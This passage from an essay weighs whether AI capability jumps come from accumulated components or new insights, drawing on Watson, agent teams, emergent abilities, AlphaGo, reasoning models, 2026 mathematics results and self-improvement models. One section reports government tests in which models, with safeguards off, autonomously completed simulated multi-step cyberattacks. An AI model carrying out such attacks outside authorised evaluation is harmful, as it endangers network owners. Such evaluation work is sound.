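IBM's Watson, which won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, is a much better example of the benefits of combining parts. *Building Watson* (David Ferrucci and colleagues, 2010) describes how the system used more than a hundred techniques to analyse clues, find possible answers and judge them.

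For each clue, Watson searched a large collection of text and listed many candidate answers. More than 50 scorers then rated each candidate on different kinds of evidence, such as whether it was the right type of thing or whether the dates matched. If a clue asked for a nineteenth-century novelist born in Portsmouth, the answer would be Charles Dickens. A scorer that checked only birthplace would rate the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel just as highly, and one that checked only profession would do the same for Thomas Hardy, but combining the two scores would put Dickens first. IBM trained a statistical model on old clues to decide how to weight each score, and Watson answered only when its combined confidence was high enough.

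In early tests in 2006, the system got only about 15 percent of clues right. By the end of 2008, it got about 70 percent right when it answered only the 70 percent of clues it was most confident about. *Jeopardy!* champions still did better, but Watson reached their level over the next two years. The team ran more than 5,000 experiments to decide what to add or change. Progress was fast, but it came through a long series of versions, and no single addition suddenly made the others work.

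Watson also depended on a lot of hardware. The 2008 version took about two hours to answer one question on a single processor, so IBM spread the work over some 2,500 cores to cut the time to a few seconds. Its skill did not transfer easily. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a project to have Watson advise on cancer treatment, then shelved it without using it on patients.

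Aristo, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, came closer to a jump. It answered school science questions by combining several solvers, some of which searched text while others reasoned over tables and facts. In a 2016 competition on similar eighth-grade questions, the best of hundreds of teams scored just under 60 percent. By 2019 Aristo had passed 90 percent on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams from New York's eighth-grade exam. Most of the rise came from adding solvers built on new, general-purpose language models, the best of which scored nearly as well alone as the full set of solvers.

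### Mixture-of-experts models

Many current language models use a design called "mixture of experts", but they only slightly resemble collections of expert systems. In Mixtral, for example, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023, each of the 32 layers has its own router and its own eight small networks, called experts. For each piece of text, the router scores all eight experts, sends the text to the two with the highest scores, and adds their outputs, weighted by those scores. Mixtral therefore uses only about 13 billion of its 47 billion adjustable numbers at a time, which reduces the computation needed to run it.

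Developers don't assign subjects to the experts. They train the experts and the routers together, and each adjusts to what the others do. They also usually reward the routers for spreading the work evenly, so that a few experts don't do everything. An expert could not answer a question on its own, because it performs only one small step of the calculation in one layer.

Mistral's researchers looked for specialisation by topic and found hardly any. The routers sent text about biology and text about philosophy to much the same experts. They responded more to the form of the text, and often sent the spaces that indent computer code to the same expert. Some later models with many smaller experts, such as OLMoE, have experts that activate more often on scientific papers or code, but this division emerged from training and matches human fields only loosely. The success of these models is evidence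 that their design uses compute more efficiently, but it is little evidence that separately built specialists become more capable when connected.

### Teams of agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser and checking each result before choosing the next step. A team of connected agents is much closer to Drexler's picture of AI services than a mixture of experts is. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none newer than 2025, and gave teams and single agents the same total budget so that a larger team could not win simply by doing more work.

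The teams had four structures. In independent teams, agents worked alone, and a program joined their answers without checking them. In centralised teams, a coordinator divided up the task and reviewed the results. In decentralised teams, agents discussed the problem with one another. Hybrid teams had both a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents.

| Task | Single agent's success | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
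|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Research on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office work | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Teams of agents helped most with financial analysis because the work divides easily. One agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations, and the coordinator combines their findings. But making an object in Minecraft often takes three steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, move the materials into place, and craft the object. A team might assign one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although a single agent could see both at once. The agents used much of their budget on messages and had less left for planning.

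The average change in performance across all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3 percent. Adding agents also tended to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time, since there was less left to gain and the coordination overhead remained. If that pattern holds, better models will make small teams less useful on any given task, though people will also give the models harder tasks.

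Kim and colleagues estimate that coordination failures multiplied errors about 17-fold in independent teams and about 4-fold in centralised ones. These figures measure extra work in the agents' records. When the researchers counted failed tasks instead, teams had about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many failures as single agents. A coordinator's checks probably help, as expected from the arithmetic of reliability, but by less than the larger figures imply.

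In finance, the score of Google's models rose from 28 to 74 percent when they were combined in centralised teams, with no change to the models. This resembles the leap that accumulation theorists expect from connecting parts, but it appeared in only one kind of task, and in another, combining the models lowered performance. Kim and colleagues also found that performance rose linearly with the models' general ability, with no point at which better models suddenly made teams work.

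Their teams had at most four agents, so the experiment doesn't show what much larger teams could do. *The Mythical Man-Month*, a 1975 book by the engineer Fred Brooks, argues that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because they all have to keep each other informed. Four people form 6 pairs, eight form 28, and sixteen form 120. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar problem among agents that build web applications. The amount of text each agent processed fell as the team grew to about eight, then rose again, so a team of sixteen processed more than twice as much text as a team of eight. This result doesn't measure the quality of the finished applications, and better organisation might let teams grow larger before the text per agent starts to rise. Lenat and Marcus mention the same problem among people at Cycorp, where experiments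 with larger teams generally reduced the company's total output.

### Tools and skill libraries

Giving one model better tools avoids most of the coordination needed to combine specialised systems. In July 2025 xAI reported that Grok 4 scored about 25 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. A version that used tools and ran several agents in parallel scored 44 percent. These additions to an existing model produced a large gain, although some of it came from the extra computing that the agents used.

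Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, built a skill library, a store of methods it could reuse. It wrote a short program for each thing it learned to do and kept the ones that worked. It could then combine simple skills into complicated ones, and it found about three times as many different items as earlier agents. Its skills accumulated in the way Lenat wanted, since each one made the next easier, but this happened in a game that gave quick and clear feedback.

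*SkillsBench* (2026) tested written instructions for more ordinary work. Agents attempted 86 tasks in 11 fields, first without help and then with human-written guides. The guides raised the average success rate by 16 percentage points. The gain was 52 points in health care but less than 5 in software engineering, where models probably knew most of the methods already. Agents did worse with the guides on 16 tasks. Short guides with two or three parts worked better than exhaustive ones.

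When the agents wrote their own guides before starting, they gained nothing on average. They could use procedural knowledge but could not reliably produce it, so people still had to supply it, as they did for Cyc. The result applies to models from early 2026, and unlike Voyager, the agents had no chance to revise their guides after seeing what worked. If newer models can write guides that help them as much as human-written ones do, accumulation could speed up considerably.

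### Specialised and general models

If capability grew mainly by adding specialists, the best system in each field should be one built for that field. In work that depends on language, general models have often caught up quickly. Google trained Med-PaLM 2 for medicine, and in 2023 it scored 86.5 percent on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Later that year, Microsoft researchers got 90.2 percent from GPT-4, a general model, by choosing better examples for its instructions and combining several of its answers.

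OpenAI ran a more direct comparison in 2025, using problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. One system was a version of OpenAI's o1 model prepared specially for the contest. It split problems into parts, generated thousands of programs, and used hand-designed rules to choose which to submit. Under the contest's normal limit of 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points. The newer, more general o3 scored 395 under the same limit, enough for a gold medal, without the hand-designed rules. It had learned by itself to write simple, slow programs and use them to check its faster ones.

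The comparison does not show the effect of generality alone, because o3 was also a newer model with more training. But further general training supplied most of what the special strategy added, much as Sutton's bitter lesson predicts. Specialisation has lasted better where the task has its own kind of data. Dedicated chess programs still beat language models easily, and AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from known structures and genetic sequences. A general model can use such programs as tools instead of replacing them, and an important part of the combined system's skill then still comes from a specialist.

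### Language models as accumulated knowledge

Supporters of accumulation can fairly reply to Cyc's failure that language models acquired the broad knowledge Lenat wanted from ordinary human writing. Lenat did not see language models as a vindication. He and Marcus argued in 2023 that these models still understood too little about everyday life. They reported that ChatGPT had said Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. They wanted to combine Cyc with a language model so that each could check the other's conclusions. Later models rarely make mistakes that simple, and developers improved them mostly with more training and better data, without adding a store of hand-written common sense.

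An earlier experiment shows that accumulating text was not enough. In 2006 Google published counts of phrases up to five words long, taken from about a trillion words of web pages. The counts were useful for translation and correcting spelling because they showed which words tend to follow which others. But they could not be used to answer an unfamiliar question or write a coherent page, since almost every long sentence is new and has no entry in a table of phrases. GPT-3 could do both to some extent, although OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion words and parts of words, less than a third as much text.

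The difference lay in the training method and the computing power behind it. A neural network has to predict text it has never seen with a limited set of adjustable numbers, so it does better if it finds patterns that apply in many places. Yudkowsky made the same point about stored sums and the rule for carrying, but here the network finds the rule by working through the examples. Language models are therefore built from accumulated knowledge, but they became possible only once researchers had a training method that could turn text into general skills and enough computing power to run it.

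## Abrupt jumps on record and their causes

Large jumps in older technologies often had more than one cause, just as language models needed human writing, a training method and powerful computers all at once. AI Impacts examined 38 trends from about 21 fields, including bridge spans, explosives and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It found ten events that clearly put a measure more than a century ahead of its earlier trend. Another 53 events caused smaller jumps, or jumps in trends too irregular to judge with confidence.

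Twelve of the 38 trends contained at least one large, clear jump. The share for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers picked trends where they expected jumps. Even in this sample, large jumps accounted for only about 14 percent of the progress in an average trend.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 1,000 | Unclear, but four taller pyramids soon followed |
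| *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Cable replaced ships |
| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The first cable had failed after about a month |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the ocean | 351 | Aircraft could at last fly far enough |
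| George Washington Bridge | Length of span | over 100 | New design theory and a valuable crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 | New physics, a threshold and huge spending |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed across the ocean | about 500 | Rockets could at last fly far enough |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Working temperature | 140 | A new class of materials |

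Many of these causes are guesses, but the aircraft case is fairly clear. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have beaten ships to that speed by only six years. Aircraft kept getting faster while their range was still too short, so the first one to cross without stopping averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Speed and range had both improved gradually, and the record jumped when aircraft could fly far enough to cross. AI Impacts notes that anyone following rockets could have predicted the missile jump in the same way.

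The jumps in flight and missiles resemble accumulation, where capability leaps once the last missing part is added. Nuclear weapons and the superconductor depended on new science, so they are closer to insight. The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun were jumps because somebody was willing to build a much bigger ship or gun, similar to how an AI company might suddenly spend far more on compute.

Fifteen of the 38 trends also changed their growth rate sharply at some point, and in fourteen such a change coincided with a jump. AI Impacts calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, a real jump is a reason to expect further fast progress.

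Jumps were also much more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship. Trends in these features averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years of progress, compared with 0.7 for other trends. A score on one AI test is also a narrow feature, so it should jump more readily than the overall usefulness of AI. The survey's two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, contained no jump of ten years or more.

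### Abilities that appear at a certain size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not have predicted it. In one example, arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models got almost no answers right until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then accuracy rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much compute.

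Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method produced most of these jumps. Suppose an answer has four digits, and successively larger models get each digit right 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent of the time. They get the whole answer right about 3, 13, 41 and 81 percent of the time. A test that gives no credit for partly correct answers makes steady improvement look sudden.

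When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the jump in its performance became a smooth curve. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities they counted in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image-processing networks by scoring them more harshly.

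The jumps can still be important. A bank can't use a sum with one wrong digit, so a score that gives no partial credit may be the one that matters to it. But the finding means that people can often anticipate such a jump if they also track a more gradual measure.

Some jumps still appear when researchers change the metric. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared test scores with each model's error in predicting text. On several tests, models did no better than chance until that error fell below a certain level, even when the researchers used a continuous score instead of marking answers right or wrong.

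Zhao and colleagues (2025) found another kind of jump in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*. They trained the same small networks many times from different random starting numbers. On some tasks the runs split into two groups, those that learned the rule and those that didn't, and the share that learned it rose gradually with network size. Suppose 30 percent of runs succeed at one size and 60 percent at the next. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 42 percent chance of seeing the small one fail and the large one succeed. That jump would be real on any metric, even though the probability of success rose smoothly. The largest language models are too expensive to train many times, so their developers could rarely tell whether a jump arose this way.

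In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found that results on particular tasks followed a simple, predictable line only 39 percent of the time. The other cases included noisy curves, declining performance and sudden breakthroughs.

An ability that appears abruptly as models are scaled up may still develop gradually over time. If it goes from absent to reliable over a tenfold increase in training compute, and training compute grows about fourfold a year, the change takes more than a year and a half. It can happen faster only if a developer greatly increases spending in one step or improves the training method.

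### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Grace's 2013 report on algorithms found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is a unit of handicap, worth about one amateur rank. By 2015 the best programs, such as Crazy Stone, played like strong amateurs. That October, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

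*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver et al., 2016) rated AlphaGo at 2,890 on a single machine and Crazy Stone at 1,929. It put one amateur rank at roughly 230 points, so AlphaGo was about four ranks, or four years of progress, ahead of Crazy Stone. A version running on many machines scored 3,140, about five years ahead. Both leads fall well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity.

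DeepMind kept improving the program quickly. AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185 in 2017, about fourteen ranks above Crazy Stone. That gain would have been a moderate discontinuity if it had come in one step, but it took two years and several versions. Converting ratings to ranks is also doubtful at that level, because ratings from games between closely related programs can exaggerate differences in strength.

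Hardware explains part of the first jump. With one graphics chip instead of eight, AlphaGo's rating fell to about 2,180, about one rank above Crazy Stone. Going from eight chips to 176 added another rank or so. But the version that beat Lee used 48 of Google's AI chips, and AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against it using four on a single machine, so faster hardware during play can't explain that result.

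The main new idea in AlphaGo Zero was to let search and learning improve each other. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. The program searches ahead from those suggestions and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusts the network to suggest that better move first, so the next search starts from better suggestions. Programs had been using a similar kind of search since 2006, and neural networks are much older.

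The first AlphaGo learned from roughly 30 million positions from strong human players' games. AlphaGo Zero used none of them, but OpenAI estimated in 2018 that training it took about 300,000 times as many operations as training AlexNet had five years earlier. Jones applied the same method to Hex and found that playing strength rose smoothly with compute, so the abrupt part was finding the method and deciding to use so much compute on it.

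AlphaZero, a more general version, also learned chess. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish that DeepMind published in 2018, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. That corresponds to a lead of about 50 Elo points, roughly what chess programs had been gaining each year. The same idea therefore brought a jump equal to four or five years of usual progress in Go, but only about one year in chess. Programmers had already refined chess programs for decades, which left less room for a new method to improve on them. This fits Christiano's expectation that jumps will be smaller in fields where people have already worked hard.

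### Reasoning models

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model until then. Few earlier models had scored much above zero on the exam, so there is hardly a trend to compare this apparently huge leap with.

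The research organisation METR has a longer-running measure. It times people on software tasks and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which was not a reasoning model, managed tasks of 28 minutes. The full version of o1, released in December, managed 39 minutes. At the seven-month doubling rate, that increase would have taken a little over three months. It took about two, so o1 was roughly a month ahead of the trend.

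Reasoning models are better described as a change in growth rate than as a jump. Their scores on Epoch AI's index rise 8 points a year faster than those of other models, and 8 points equal 16 months of progress at the slower rate. But the acceleration that Ho and colleagues found began several months before o1, so reasoning training may not have caused all of it.

OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method in January 2025. Its researchers took a language model they had already trained and gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote several attempts at each problem. A program rewarded the correct ones, and training made the model more likely to reason that way again. The model, R1-Zero, went from 16 to 71 percent on the same mathematics exam without seeing any worked solutions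 by people. Its answers became longer, and it went back to check earlier steps more often.

DeepSeek later put the computing cost of the extra training at about $294,000, compared with nearly $6 million for the underlying model. This small amount of additional compute produced a very large gain, which is good evidence for a new method. But as Millidge noted, training by trial and error depends on what a model has already learned from text.

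In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested how much of reasoning models' ability already existed in the original models by letting both try each problem many times. The reasoning models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved as many or more. If a model solves a problem once in 50 tries on average, it has about a 98 percent chance of solving it at least once in 200. Training can raise its success rate on a single try from 2 to 70 percent without adding to the problems it could eventually solve.

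This doesn't hold in every case. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts it had. Even so, the first reasoning models probably drew mostly on abilities that language models already had. They also needed more compute for each answer, and o1's accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI let it think for longer. An insight started the change, but the size of the change depended on accumulated knowledge and compute.

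### Offensive cyber tests in 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a complete cyberattack on simulated company networks, one of which requires 32 steps. Its March 2026 paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, reports the earlier trend. With a budget of 10 million tokens (words and parts of words), GPT-4o from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8, a gain of about five and a half steps a year.

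With up to 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April and became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. At the earlier rate, a gain of six steps would have taken about 13 months. It took about two, so the model was nearly a year early. This estimate is rough because the earlier rate comes from tests with a smaller token budget. Epoch AI used about fifteen tests and estimated that the model was seven months early.

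The jump looks larger if only complete attacks are counted, because they went from none to three in ten. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a run ended at the first failure, an average of 16 steps would require 95.4 percent reliability per step, and an average of 22 would require 97.6 percent. The chance of finishing would rise from 22 to 46 percent, so cutting errors by about half would about double the number of complete attacks. The real steps differ in difficulty, however, and a single hard one can stop a model on every run.

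More computing helped about as much as the better model did. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens took Opus 4.6 from 9.8 steps to 16, and switching to Mythos Preview at the larger budget added another six. The next model to finish the network came from OpenAI, and a secret technique that only Anthropic had would not explain why it reached a similar level. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees such gains as a by-product of general improvements in areas like programming and autonomy.

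The most abrupt result came in December 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models compromised the test network without help in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute had hardened the network and planted no way in. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168. The tests had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start, so the result does not mean they could do the same to any well-defended company.

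A change from never to always has no size in years, because there is no earlier trend to extend. The security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on tests of varying difficulty, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a more gradual picture:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
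| Real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Complete attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Success roughly doubled on most of these tests and rose more than fourfold on the easy challenges. This is a large improvement, but two models are too few to establish a trend for measuring it in years. The results suggest that the jump on AISI's network reflected both a broad rise in ability and all-or-nothing scoring.

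Nobody outside OpenAI can say what caused that rise, because the testers worked only with finished models. To separate the causes, they would need versions trained with different amounts of compute, different data or different methods, and OpenAI has not released any. The breadth of the improvement is weak evidence against a specialised cyber component, but a general insight, a larger training run or better data could each have produced it.

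### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

By February 2026, seven months after the olympiad gold medals, AI systems could do some research mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a challenge in which models had a week to answer ten research-level questions and solved more than half. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems on whose main questions no one had made progress for at least a decade. Willison's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) notes that an internal version of Astra found the solutions for less than $2,000 each.

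Results on much more famous problems followed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down in a finite time. Whether they can had been an open question for about 90 years. On 6 October, OpenAI published 372 groups of results at once. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) called that day one of the biggest in mathematical history. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even finding good approximate answers to many optimisation problems is extremely hard.

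In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the proof's length as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. Byrnes had used the ordinary Riemann hypothesis, which the generalised one includes, to illustrate how long a discovery can take despite enormous rewards.

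Nobody has a good metric for the size of this jump. The number of long-standing problems solved by AI was close to zero for decades and rose by hundreds in a day. But the papers Aaronson links are dated 23 September to 5 October, so OpenAI released in one day papers that had accumulated over nearly two weeks. A model that can do most of a proof also adds nothing to the count. For example, the count would have left out a weaker result that AI proved before the full Riemann hypothesis was proved, which limits how far the relevant numbers can be from where the hypothesis places them.

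The size of a result also depends on what one measures. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three of them. The exponential-time hypothesis held that every method for solving it takes time proportional to at least 2 to the power *cn*, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is some fixed positive number. In a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's model found a method whose exponent grows roughly as

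*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*).

This eventually falls below *cn* for any *c*, so the hypothesis is false. But the saving grows very slowly. The fraction multiplying *n* is about 0.97 for a million variables and 0.84 for a trillion, ignoring constant factors and using base-2 logarithms. The result would be an enormous leap if measured by theoretical surprise, but a very small one if measured by practical running time. Fortnow adds that the method gives nothing new for other hard problems such as the travelling salesman.

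### What the laboratories disclosed

OpenAI published more about the computing used to run its model than about how it made the model. Conover (2026) reports in *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that OpenAI used thousands of agents for Navier–Stokes. They finished about 88 hours after the first ones started. The October results needed much less computing. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent.

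A few hours of an ordinary product's computing produced the average result, so running many copies for a long time cannot be the main explanation, and the model itself must have improved. OpenAI said it decided to try the Millennium Prize problems partly because of a "step change in performance" of its internal model (quoted in Willison, 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*). OpenAI did not say whether a bigger training run, better data or a new method caused that change.

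Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that outsiders know nothing about the system's architecture, training or failure rate. He thought the system might be a real step towards AGI, or only a clever use of Lean and computer-generated data in a field where answers can be checked. He is right about architecture and training, but OpenAI did give some information about failures. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, or roughly eleven for each group of results.

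Marcus's second possibility looks less likely after the cyber tests. A version of Astra solved the ten problems in August, and GPT-6 Astra then did much better than its predecessor at attacking simulated networks. A technique that worked only with Lean would not have helped with those attacks. But attacks can also be checked automatically, so neither result is much evidence about tasks without clear answers.

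Accumulated knowledge could have contributed in ways that outsiders cannot trace. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked with Alpöge on problems related to Navier–Stokes for almost a year and had entered their drafts into OpenAI's programming tool. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on those sessions. By his account, the company replied that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer the question about training. The source of some ideas in that proof therefore remains uncertain, though training on those sessions could hardly explain hundreds of results in other areas.

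The proofs contain ideas that surprised specialists. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code". A model that only retrieved known arguments would not have produced this. But the proof's originality doesn't show whether the developers needed an original idea to build the model. People have also begun to understand some of the new mathematics. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler refutations of the exponential-time hypothesis within days, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, pointed to another a month later.

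The timing of the two companies' results is some of the best evidence about the cause. Anthropic published its own refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis soon after OpenAI's. On 23 November, both released proofs that VP and VNP are different, which is a simpler algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the two papers prove lower bounds of different strength, so neither company simply copied the other's proof. Something both companies had must have made these results possible, since one team's secret insight would not explain the timing.

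The companies may have shared large training runs, similar training on checkable problems, or a new idea that each found separately, but the coincidence alone doesn't show which. The companies also influence each other. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and knowing that a problem is within reach helps.

*The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) treats the whole decade as one acceleration, beginning with AlphaGo, growing with language models and reasoning agents, and intensifying in the summer and autumn of 2026. Published experiments show roughly how much each cause contributed to AlphaGo and the first reasoning models. For the 2026 results, the companies have kept secret the training compute, the data, and the tests that remove one change at a time, which together would settle the matter. They have also kept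 secret how much AI helped with the research. Any confident claim that the mathematical leap came from scale, better data or a new insight is therefore a guess.

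## Whether faster research can supply the missing insights

If AI lacks some important idea, fast AI researchers might find it sooner than people would, so speed and insight may both contribute to a leap.

Suppose the next big insight would take today's researchers 20 years. If AI doubled the speed of research, the insight would arrive in 10 years. If research speed doubled every year, the first four years would produce 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 years' worth of work, and the remaining five years' worth would take less than four months. Both estimates assume that AI speeds up the particular work that leads to the insight, which is the main point in doubt.

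### The loop and the pile

Yudkowsky's argument from self-improvement starts with compound interest: an investor who reinvests the returns on a bond instead of spending them receives more each year. People have accumulated knowledge for thousands of years with much the same brains, but an AI that improved its own methods would also get better at improving them. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected such a loop either to stall quickly or to accelerate sharply. He thought it would stay at a pace people could follow only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate, which he considered unlikely.

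In 2008, Yudkowsky's main comparison was already the nuclear pile that he later used against Christiano. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) recounts how the physicist Enrico Fermi calculated that the reaction would sustain itself once the pile had 57 layers. On 2 December 1942, the team withdrew a control rod in stages. Each time, the radiation rose and then levelled off. After they pulled the rod out one more foot, the radiation kept climbing and doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the reaction run for 28 minutes, long enough for a 16,000-fold rise, although each neutron produced an average of only 1.0006 new ones.

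Even below the threshold for runaway growth, a feedback loop in AI research amplifies what people put in. If each improvement leads to half as much further improvement, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, so progress becomes twice as fast and then stays at that speed. AI research could therefore double its pace without the loop ever running away.

Yudkowsky also explained that the comparison partly fails because every fission repeats the one before, while an AI would have to find a new improvement each time. Nobody can repeat Newton's steps to get a calculus twice as powerful. He expected the loop to close fully only when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. By his account, then, speeding up routine research might not be enough.

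### Easy gains run out

Hanson had already given the main objection in the 1998 discussion. He wrote that people who expect a runaway imagine an engineer redesigning itself to be 1 percent smarter, and assume that the next 1 percent will take no more work. If the first step takes a week, each later step takes about 1 percent less time than the one before, and infinitely many steps take only 101 weeks. But if each step needs 1 percent more work than the last, every step takes a week. If it needs 2 percent more, each step takes longer than the last.

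Hanson expected the work to get harder because people make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and later years add less. Factory workers improve quickly at first and then more slowly. Average IQ scores rose for most of the twentieth century without accelerating. None of these cases involves a mind that can redesign itself, so they are only rough guides to what an AI could do.

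Yudkowsky reasonably asked why the easy gains should run out near the human level and not far above it. Pointing to diminishing returns isn't enough to answer him, because the answer depends on how fast the work gets harder compared with how fast the researchers improve.

### How fast the work gets harder

A simple model expresses this comparison as a single number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work a fixed set of chips can do. The model assumes that AI does all the research, so research speed is proportional to software efficiency.

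For efficiency to double once, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. But the researchers are now twice as fast, so it takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1,023 years |
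| 0.9 | 1.08 times | 14.5 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |

When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. At *r* = 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 3.4 years, though real software would reach some limit first. So there is a threshold, as Yudkowsky thought, but behaviour near it is less extreme than he suggested. For any *r* between 0.9 and 1.2, efficiency rises a thousandfold over 6 to 15 years, so progress neither fizzles out nor explodes within days.

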